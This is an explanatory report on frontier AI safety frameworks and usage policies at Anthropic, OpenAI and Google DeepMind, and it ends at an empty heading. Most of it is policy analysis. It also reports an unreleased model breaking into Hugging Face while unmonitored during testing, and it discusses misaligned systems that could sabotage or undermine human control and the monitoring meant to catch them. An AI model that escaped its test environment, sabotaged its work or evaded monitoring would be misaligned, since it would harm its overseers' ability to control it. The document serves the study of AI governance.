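# Capability Thresholds and Usage Policies: How Two Kinds of AI Restriction Work Together and Conflict

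## Restricting a model by what it can do or by what it is used for

Companies that develop large AI models restrict them by what the models can do and by what people use them for. A company puts its rules about capability in a frontier safety framework, a published document that sets capability thresholds and explains how the company will test for them and respond. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on its answers or security for the files that contain it. The company's rules about use make up its usage policy, or acceptable use policy, which customers accept by contract. A usage policy is one form of use restriction, which is any rule in a contract, licence or law that depends on the application rather than the model's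 ability.

Much of the concern behind both kinds of rule is about misuse, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Harm that comes from an accident or from incompetence is therefore not misuse, and Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harmful. Misalignment is a different danger, in which a model pursues aims or methods that neither its developer nor its user wanted, so harm can occur without anyone intending it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has thresholds for both. Usage policies deal mostly with misuse, but they can also attach conditions to legitimate uses where mistakes would do serious harm. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) introduced such conditions for "high-risk" uses,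 including healthcare decisions and legal guidance.

Rules on use came first. When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 language model to outside programmers in June 2020, it announced that it would cut off access for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faked grassroots support). The same year, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed licences restricting how people use models and code that developers give away. It argued that ethical guidelines had no force, whereas such a licence gives the owner grounds to sue. In 2022, OpenAI and two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, recommended usage guidelines to the whole industry in a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models*. Responsible-AI licences with such restrictions have since become common, but they are not the norm. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence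 to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found them on 12.1% of the licensed models on the sharing site Hugging Face, against 61.5% with ordinary open-source licences.

Capability thresholds followed in 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September. That version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks. The UK government announced that in the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also made a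 commitment about use, promising to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", according to the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks.

### Five differences

Suppose someone asks a model how to alter a virus so that an existing vaccine no longer protects against it. The model may be reliable only when repeating a textbook, or it may be strong enough to guide a person with an undergraduate science degree through the work. The same request could come from a student with an essay due, a vaccine researcher preparing for new variants, or an attacker who wants to start an epidemic.

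A capability threshold restricts a model based on what it can do. Anthropic has one for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A model crosses this threshold as soon as it can give that help, even if nobody has asked for it. A usage policy restricts what people use a model for, regardless of the model's ability. An attacker who asks a weak model for help making such a weapon breaks the policy even if the answer is useless.

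Real frameworks mix the two kinds of restriction. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misalignment depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much sensitive material it can reach. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compares capability with two other possible triggers for restricting a model. The first is the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but only a loose proxy for danger. The second is the estimated probability and size of the harm, which is closer to what matters but very hard to estimate. Most companies have settled on capability as the compromise, though the Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after release.

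The rules also bind different parties. A framework binds the company that wrote it, and Anthropic describes its own as voluntary. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds anyone who submits input to its products, including businesses that build on Claude and their customers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), which compares 30 developers, explains that such policies get their legal force from terms of service or a copyright licence, and that they shift responsibility for harm from the developer to the user. Meta's Llama licences even require users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims.

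The two kinds of restriction also apply at different times. Companies with frameworks typically test a model during training, before release and again afterwards, so a developer may have to deal with the virus question months before the public can ask it. A usage policy applies only once somebody uses the model.

A company tests a model to find out whether it has reached a capability threshold. For example, it might measure how much better novices do at a biological task with the model's help than without it. To establish that someone has broken a usage policy, the company needs evidence about that person, and one message is rarely enough. Anderljung and Hazell note that a question about the most effective ways to hack a network could come from a criminal or from a professional checking the network's defences. They suggest looking at a user's behaviour across many requests. With an open-weight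 model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer may see no requests at all. McDuff and colleagues point out that code scanners can find a licensed model inside a project but may not reveal how people use the model.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company is in breach only if it fails to respond as it promised. The consequences of a breach depend largely on the company. Anthropic promises to investigate reports of noncompliance from its staff and to notify its board if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. Since February 2026, it has also presented the most demanding responses as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. California now adds some outside pressure by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A user who breaks the usage policy faces more immediate consequences: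 a warning, slower or limited service, suspension, or loss of the account.

### From ability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the path to harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. For most purposes, four links are enough: ability, access, use and harm. In the virus example, the strong model acquires its knowledge of biology in training (ability), the company opens the model to the public (access), the attacker gets instructions and follows them (use), and people fall ill (harm).

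Capability thresholds act on ability and access. The company measures the ability and, if the result is bad enough, filters the model's answers, limits who may have the model or withholds it. A usage policy tries to discourage certain uses by threatening a penalty. But the penalty, a closed account, acts on access, so Bernardi and colleagues class the enforcement of terms of service with measures on the spread of a capability. The two kinds of rule therefore share many of the same measures. For example, Anthropic thinks its first biological threshold will probably require, among other measures, quick detection of Usage Policy violations. Neither kind of rule does much about the last link in the chain. That falls to others, such as police, health services, and the companies that synthesise chemicals to order, which Anderljung and Hazell would require to screen what customers ask for.

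Acting early in the chain has a price, because at that point the developer knows little about what any particular person intends. Anderljung and Hazell call the resulting balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios:

Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly a measure reduces misuse with how strongly it reduces legitimate use. Their product is the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost.

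Some invented figures show how this works for the virus question. Suppose the strong model receives one such question from an attacker for every 100,000 from students and researchers, and answering the attacker does, on average, a million times as much harm as answering a legitimate user does good. The Value Ratio is then 10. A filter that stops 90% of attackers and 30% of everyone else has a Targetedness Ratio of 3, so it prevents 30 times as much harm as the good it blocks. With the same filter and mix of users on the weak model, answering an attacker does only a hundred times as much harm as answering a legitimate user does good. The Value Ratio drops to 0.001, and the filter blocks over 300 times as much good as the harm it prevents. A capability threshold is, in effect, an estimate of how capable a model must be before the filter prevents more harm than the good it blocks. Nobody has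 good numbers for this estimate, which is one reason to expect disagreement about where thresholds belong.

Anderljung and Hazell think restricting a model's abilities and access to it is justified when later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large and a reasonably targeted method exists. Their example from chemistry meets these conditions. In 2021 two researchers reversed the scoring in MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, so that it rewarded toxicity. It listed over 40,000 toxins within hours on an old laptop. Chemical weapons are hard to defend against once made, so Anderljung and Hazell favour filtering out the most toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results to develop countermeasures.

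### Four combinations

The model either has the dangerous ability or lacks it, and the policy either permits the use or forbids it. The table applies both rules to each combination, assuming the developer runs the model on its own computers and can see the requests.

| | Permitted use | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| **Model lacks the dangerous ability** | *A student asks the weak model.* Capability threshold: not crossed, so no extra safeguards. Usage policy: no breach. | *An attacker asks the weak model.* Capability threshold: not crossed, so no extra safeguards. Usage policy: breach; the developer may suspend the account. |
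| **Model has the dangerous ability** | *A student or vaccine researcher asks the strong model.* Capability threshold: crossed; a filter may block the answer. Usage policy: no breach. | *An attacker asks the strong model.* Capability threshold: crossed; a filter may block the answer. Usage policy: breach; the developer may close the account. |

Usage policies forbid many more uses of models below the capability thresholds than the virus example suggests. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibitions across the 30 policies. The most common covered misinformation and harassment, each in 26 policies, and a person can do plenty of both with a model below the thresholds. Only 7 policies explicitly mentioned weapons.

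The filter can block legitimate requests from the student and the researcher with the strong model because it cannot determine their motives. It is usually a real-time classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers as they appear. Anthropic tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and it lets some people in the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards.

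The line between permitted and forbidden uses can be hard to draw. Anthropic prohibits using its products to alter biological agents' resistance to medical countermeasures. The wording covers this activity whatever the motive. A vaccine researcher who asks which mutations to expect is probably complying, but one who designs a resistant strain to test a new vaccine against it may not be. The rules on weapons have no explicit exception like the one for authorised security research in the rules on hacking.

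The comparison in the table changes for an open-weight model. Users can remove the filter, sometimes easily. Anderljung and Hazell note that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, this only required deleting a few lines of code. The licence still forbids the same uses, but the developer has no user accounts to close.

### What "conflict" can mean

A usage policy may allow a request that a model's capability safeguards block. For example, the policy may let a vaccine researcher ask about likely mutations, but if the model is strong enough to cross a capability threshold, the resulting safeguards block the question. The reverse conflict, in which a capability framework permits what a usage policy forbids, is rarer than it looks. A framework that sets no threshold for harassment is not permitting harassment, so it does not conflict with a usage policy that bans it. Developers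 usually resolve real conflicts through verified access, which means vetting certain users and giving them a model with fewer blocks.

Enforcing one rule may also undermine the purpose of the other. Capability thresholds depend on good tests, and some of the best come from outsiders who try to make a model misbehave, which may break the usage policy. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and the risk of losing an account discourages this work. Capability restrictions can undermine usage policies in turn. Anderljung and Hazell warn that if developers keep their strongest models from academics for fear of misuse, society becomes worse at understanding what those models do. That would presumably make it worse at deciding which uses to forbid.

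Finally, the two kinds of restriction may compete for a legislature's support or a company's attention even where their texts are consistent, though the evidence for this is thin. Anthropic deliberately confines its framework to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. This division could protect both kinds of rule as easily as it could deprive one of support or attention. Bernardi and colleagues observed in 2024 that work on the risks of more advanced systems concentrated on the capabilities themselves, while much of the work on weaker systems tried to adapt society to them. But they count account bans among the measures on capabilities, so their distinction does not correspond exactly to the one between thresholds and usage policies. A difference in emphasis also does not prove that attention to one has harmed the other.

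## How capability thresholds are set, tested and acted on

Before a developer can release the strong model from the virus example, it has to work out who might use the model to do harm and how, find out whether the model is able to help them, choose safeguards, and judge how much danger would remain. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides this work into five steps, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows much the same order.

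### The procedure, step by step

Setting a threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm and how. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be a harm that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions narrow the list of dangers considerably before anyone tests a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet them.

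To set a threshold, Google DeepMind identifies the main routes to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them. In biology, OpenAI's lower threshold is the ability to give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could do without the model, using the tools available in 2021. If testers instead compared each model only with the previous one, each might add too little to cross the threshold, even if the combined gain were large.

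OpenAI first runs automated tests, for which it sets warning scores in advance. The biological tests cover five stages of an attack: forming the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, formulating it and releasing it. If the scores look worrying, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or probing by experts. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may get past refusals, and they give it the best software tools they have. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

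It is hard to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The same year, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below the thresholds. By February 2026, that case had become hard to make in biology. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, at what it calls reasonable cost. It had less success persuading others to act, because it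 was too uncertain about the risk to make a strong public case.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, or may have, the company has to choose safeguards. OpenAI treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems. To show that its safeguards against malicious users are adequate, it can argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists tricks, that monitoring will catch people before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI and Anthropic also call for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, because a thief may be able to remove the safeguards.

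Reviewers then have to judge how much risk remains. At Google DeepMind, they can consider how well the safeguards held up in tests, how large the release is, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and whether another developer already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. For a critical threshold they also need a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company does not quantify "acceptable" and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI's standard, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, has been criticized for similar vagueness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, judged the second version clearly better than the first but objected that OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

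The decision to release comes last. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, criticizes the framework for leaving unclear who may block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree.

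### Why ability stands in for risk

An attack that uses an AI model also requires an attacker, materials, and defences that fail. A developer can test the model before release, but not these other factors. Google DeepMind reasons that a model below all its thresholds poses acceptable risk because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to a serious attack. A low result is therefore supposed to be enough to end the inquiry, whereas a high result calls for further assessment. One weakness of this reasoning is that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so a low result cannot prove that the model is below a threshold. Another is that it covers only harms that people lack the ability to cause without help, which excludes harassment.

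A risk threshold would avoid the stand-in and restrict a model once the expected harm passed some limit. Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to start an epidemic, a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and each success kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 900 expected deaths a year:

1,000 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) × 10,000 = 900

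If only 10 people would try, it adds 9. Researchers can learn something from a laboratory study about the change in the chance of success, but not whether there are 10 attackers or 1,000. The result is 100 times larger with 1,000 attackers than with 10.

Even so, capability thresholds have come to include estimates of harm. Google DeepMind has a critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a lower "tracked" level. Both concern help for attackers with low to medium resources, but the resulting harm would be "severe" at the critical level and "significant" at the tracked level. As *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out, the company does not explain when significant harm becomes severe, so testers who knew exactly what a model could do might still disagree about which level it had reached.

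A company can know before training starts whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but ability can rise without more compute. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning were producing new abilities with less training than before. It keeps legal compute thresholds in a separate document for its regulatory duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and does not rely on them in its Preparedness Framework. In October 2024, Anthropic used compute more modestly, to help decide when to test models again. It required new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, or once six months of improvements made after a model's main training had accumulated.

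An outcome threshold is reached only after a specified outcome occurs. That makes no sense for an epidemic, which must be prevented, but it is more reasonable for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress is not in itself a disaster and the company can observe it directly. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds applies once developers have used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has substantially outpaced historical rates. The company also doubts that anyone else will put much more effort into AI research than it does. Its own experience is therefore good evidence of what its models can do in that field, whereas with weapons an attacker might well try harder than the testers did.

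### The three frameworks

METR lists capability thresholds among the common elements of the twelve frameworks it compares, which include Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, both since replaced. The current versions of the three best-known frameworks differ in where they set the thresholds and in what the companies promise to do about them.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
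|---|---|---|---|
| **Help with biological weapons** | Significant help for people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| **More advanced biological threshold** | Replaces scarce specialists in developing novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | None |
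| **Automated AI research** | Replaces all the company's research staff, or the rate of progress doubles | High: like a skilled assistant for every researcher. Critical: AI improves itself with research fully automated | AI use has substantially accelerated progress, or AI can do the work of any Google team improving AI |
| **Promised response** | Its own plan whatever rivals do; stricter recommendations for the industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Safeguards and a safety case before external release; for research thresholds, also before high-risk internal use |

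Anthropic's version took effect on 8 July 2026. It sets out, for each of four thresholds, what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do. The two are nearly the same for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections, including real-time classifiers and exemptions for trusted users, and expects them to meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

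Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ more for novel weapons. The threshold concerns a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model reaches it if it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit to make a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The company plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on early detection. It wants the industry to go further and make it unlikely that even a well-funded group could reliably defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. That would probably require security around level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute.

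The heading of Anthropic's table includes the words "or usage" because the entry on misaligned systems depends partly on how a system is used. The entry applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. Together these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to draft press releases and an identical copy to review the training code for its successor. Only the copy that reviews code comes near the threshold. The developer could bring it back below the threshold by removing its permissions, without changing the model. Testing alone cannot show whether such a system has crossed the threshold, because the company must also know what its staff use it for. Anthropic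 expects the entry to apply first inside large AI companies.

The fourth threshold concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research. Its recommendations for this threshold also cover a developer's own employees, who often have less restricted tools than the public. Under these recommendations, no employee, including the chief executive, should get significant help from the model in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will probably require an internal usage policy, with controls that staff cannot get around, so the capability threshold would require a use restriction on insiders instead of customers.

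OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A High ability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one creates an unprecedented route. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development at the Critical level of any of the three dangers until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 it had no models with Critical abilities and expected to update the framework before it did.

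The update to OpenAI's framework came late. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that its Astra model might have Critical hacking ability, but on 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was still promising to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was on hold. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold. By 28 September, the company wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue, and it was still working on a framework to codify this, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

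A second event had pushed OpenAI towards the change. One of its unreleased models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the chief scientist said monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any procedure that fits safeguards to measured ability has this problem, because someone has to run the model to measure it, and until then the safeguards rest on a guess. For models above a certain capability level, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

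Google DeepMind published its version on 17 April 2026. It has critical levels for weapons, AI research, hacking and, on an exploratory basis, manipulation. A new tracked level covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind considers more than the size of the harm when it sets security levels. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with hacking, but it recommends only RAND's security level 2 with some additions, arguing that defenders can automate too and that stronger security would slow innovation. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the company's AI research, provided the whole field adopts that level.

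### Automated research as a test of the method

Anthropic worries about automated AI research partly because it could make all the other dangers develop very quickly. The company will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

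Doubling here has a precise meaning. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. The gains multiply, so the result is 81-fold and not 18-fold:

- One normal year: 3 × 3 = 9
- Two normal years of progress in one: 9 × 9 = 81

OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a much larger speedup, in which a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and the pace holds for several months. With Anthropic's illustrative baseline of a ninefold gain per year, a year at five times the normal rate would bring a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold.

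The threshold's wording was also ambiguous. The February 2026 version described AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers noticed that this could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast may not make twice the progress, for instance if they still have to wait for the same computers.

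In July Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because 9-fold progress would otherwise take two years. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, since a steady trend could be a strong reason to expect the trend to continue. That is consistent with its aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement, but a company in this position would depend on AI for much of its progress without having met the threshold.

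It was also hard to judge whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. As a precaution, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

The current wording also lets Anthropic consider the threshold met because of progress it expects, before it observes any doubling. This gives an earlier warning than any test, since the company can act before the dangerous model exists. But the forecast is about the company's overall progress, while some of Anthropic's obligations depend on whether a specific model crosses the threshold. Its clearest duty to get an outside review arises when one of its Risk Reports, the public assessments it issues every three to six months,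 covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the research threshold. If the company declared the threshold met on expectations alone, it would be unclear whether any existing model counted. Tying the duty to the company's declaration that the threshold is met would remove this ambiguity.

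### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were sufficiently far below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 replaced this unilateral commitment with plans for the company itself and separate recommendations for the industry. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, objects that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". The objection holds even if the new policy is better, because people have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw as it becomes harder to keep.

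Anthropic answers that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. It argues that if it paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It grants that this has not happened yet. It adds that a single company might find some of the later safeguards impossible, since RAND describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

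The argument against pausing alone depends largely on whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, which Anthropic is badly placed to judge impartially. A pause might also do some good that the argument leaves out, such as convincing a government that the danger is real. But the critics need to explain what pausing alone would achieve if a less careful rival took the lead.

Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay if it has to. It promises no delay if the race is close and at least one competitor can't make that argument,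 which is the case where the old commitment would have disadvantaged it most. In that case, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The other two companies also make allowances for what competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind can treat a rival's poorly protected model as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Under either rule, one developer's careless release can lead to weaker safeguards at other companies.

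Thresholds that applied to every developer would avoid this. OpenAI has proposed some, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed limit. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set the first limit or how a developer would pass the check.

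## How usage policies are written and enforced

A usage policy has to describe in advance what people may do with a product used by hospitals, banks, students and hackers. Anthropic revises its policy about once a year. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the version in force since 12 November 2026 mostly clarifies older rules but also responds to misuse the company saw over the past year and to models that now work longer without supervision.

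### Three tiers of rules

Anthropic's usage policy begins with the Universal Usage Standards, which are prohibitions that apply to everyone. They fall under fifteen headings and range from weapons and child sexual abuse to spam, plagiarism and erotic chat. Several protect the company's control over its product. For example, users may not train another model on Claude's answers without permission, or open a new account after a ban. One prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty to the models.

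Anthropic already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but it had scattered the rules across four sections. A new section on deceptive campaigns brings them together and covers commercial as well as political deception. For instance, a shoe company may not use Claude to build ten supposedly independent review sites so that search engines and chatbots will recommend its shoes. Anthropic loosened other rules. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list.

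The second tier permits high-risk uses under certain conditions, and the third adds guidelines for particular products. A chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. Products for minors have additional rules. People who build or deploy agents (models that act through browsers and other tools) are responsible for what the agents do.

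### Conditions for high-risk uses

The high-risk rules cover eleven areas. In law, medicine and finance, they apply mainly to personal advice, such as which treatment to start or which fund to buy. In the other eight (credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits and legal status), they apply to decisions about a person, such as rejecting a tenant or ranking job applicants. Anthropic calls both kinds of output High-risk AI Recommendations and sets two conditions for them.

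The first is review by a qualified person, someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field and any licence the law requires for the work. The reviewer must examine the recommendation "meaningfully", have the authority to change it, and remain responsible for its accuracy and appropriateness. The review must happen before the advice reaches anyone who might rely on it, or before anyone carries out the decision. A chatbot that tells people what to deduct from their taxes therefore breaks the policy unless a qualified person checks each answer first.

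The second condition is disclosure. Anyone who uses Claude this way must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or who is the subject of the decision, that AI helped produce it. They do not have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model.

Neither condition applies to general information. Claude may explain how mortgages work, but both conditions apply once a bank uses Claude to decide whether a particular applicant gets a mortgage. Anthropic also exempts internal drafts, explanations of a diagnosis that a doctor has already given, and fixed formulas that require no judgement from the model. It waives the review for a few decisions that are entirely in the person's favour. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full, but if Claude recommends paying 80%, a qualified person must review the decision first. This is reasonable because the rules are meant to protect individuals, and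 the insurer bears the cost of an overpaid claim.

Anthropic would have trouble checking whether customers meet these conditions. It may see the insurer's requests to Claude, but the review happens in the insurer's office. A clerk who approves 400 recommendations an hour could look much the same in Anthropic's records as one who reads every file.

Anthropic has separate requirements for machines that act on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone. These requirements cover vehicles and drones in places where people may be present, machinery strong enough to injure, hazardous energy or materials, devices that act on the body, safety systems, and industrial processes. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services.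 If it needs operating limits to stay safe, such as a maximum speed, force or dose, the equipment or a separate controller must enforce them independently of the model's output.

Suppose Claude directs a warehouse arm whose controller caps its speed at a quarter of a metre per second. If Claude misreads a sensor and orders two metres per second, the controller still holds the arm to the cap. Telling Claude to stay below the cap would not satisfy the policy, because the limit would then depend on the model. The requirement therefore protects people from errors and misalignment as well as misuse.

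Anthropic's high-risk rules also cover more users than before. In 2025 the company presented them as requirements for consumer-facing uses, but they now apply to anyone who uses its products to make such a recommendation, including an employer who ranks applicants internally.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024 and is by far the shortest of the three.

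| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | Bans designing, producing, modifying or testing them, and software for targeting or fire control | Bans developing, procuring or using them, conventional weapons included | No separate rule; bans on violence, terrorism and illegal activity |
| **Surveillance** | Bans tracking people without consent, facial recognition, predictive policing, and building tools for these | Bans real-time biometric identification in public and unauthorised profiling; police and intelligence uses need approval | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
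| **Elections** | Bans deception, voter suppression and interference with voting; no general ban on campaigning | Bans campaigning and lobbying as well as interference | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that aim to deceive |
| **High-stakes decisions** | Qualified reviewer and disclosure; bans decisions in criminal justice | Human review in twelve listed areas; a licensed professional for tailored advice that requires a licence | Human supervision where a decision materially harms someone's rights |

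Suppose a bank lets a model approve small loans automatically and sends every likely refusal to its staff. Google's rule probably permits this, because an approval doesn't harm anyone's rights. OpenAI requires human review of steps that materially affect a person's consequential interests in areas such as credit, and approving a loan seems to qualify. Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer, since its exemption for favourable decisions covers insurance claims, healthcare and public benefits but not loans.

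The policies differ on weapons too. A licensed manufacturer that uses AI to design a legal hunting rifle breaks Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, but does not clearly break any of Google's unless designing a rifle counts as facilitating violence.

OpenAI has also adapted its wording to models that act for their users. A November 2025 copy of its *Usage policies*, kept in the documentation of the data company Databricks, restricts the automation of "high-stakes decisions". The current version restricts "high-stakes actions", which include transactions and submissions. The new wording more clearly covers an agent that files someone's visa application without a human check.

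Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all allow exceptions to their usage policies. Google may make them for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. OpenAI grants them to particular partners case by case, and Anthropic tailors some contracts for governments. So customers can't always tell from the published policy what a company will allow.

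### What counts as a use

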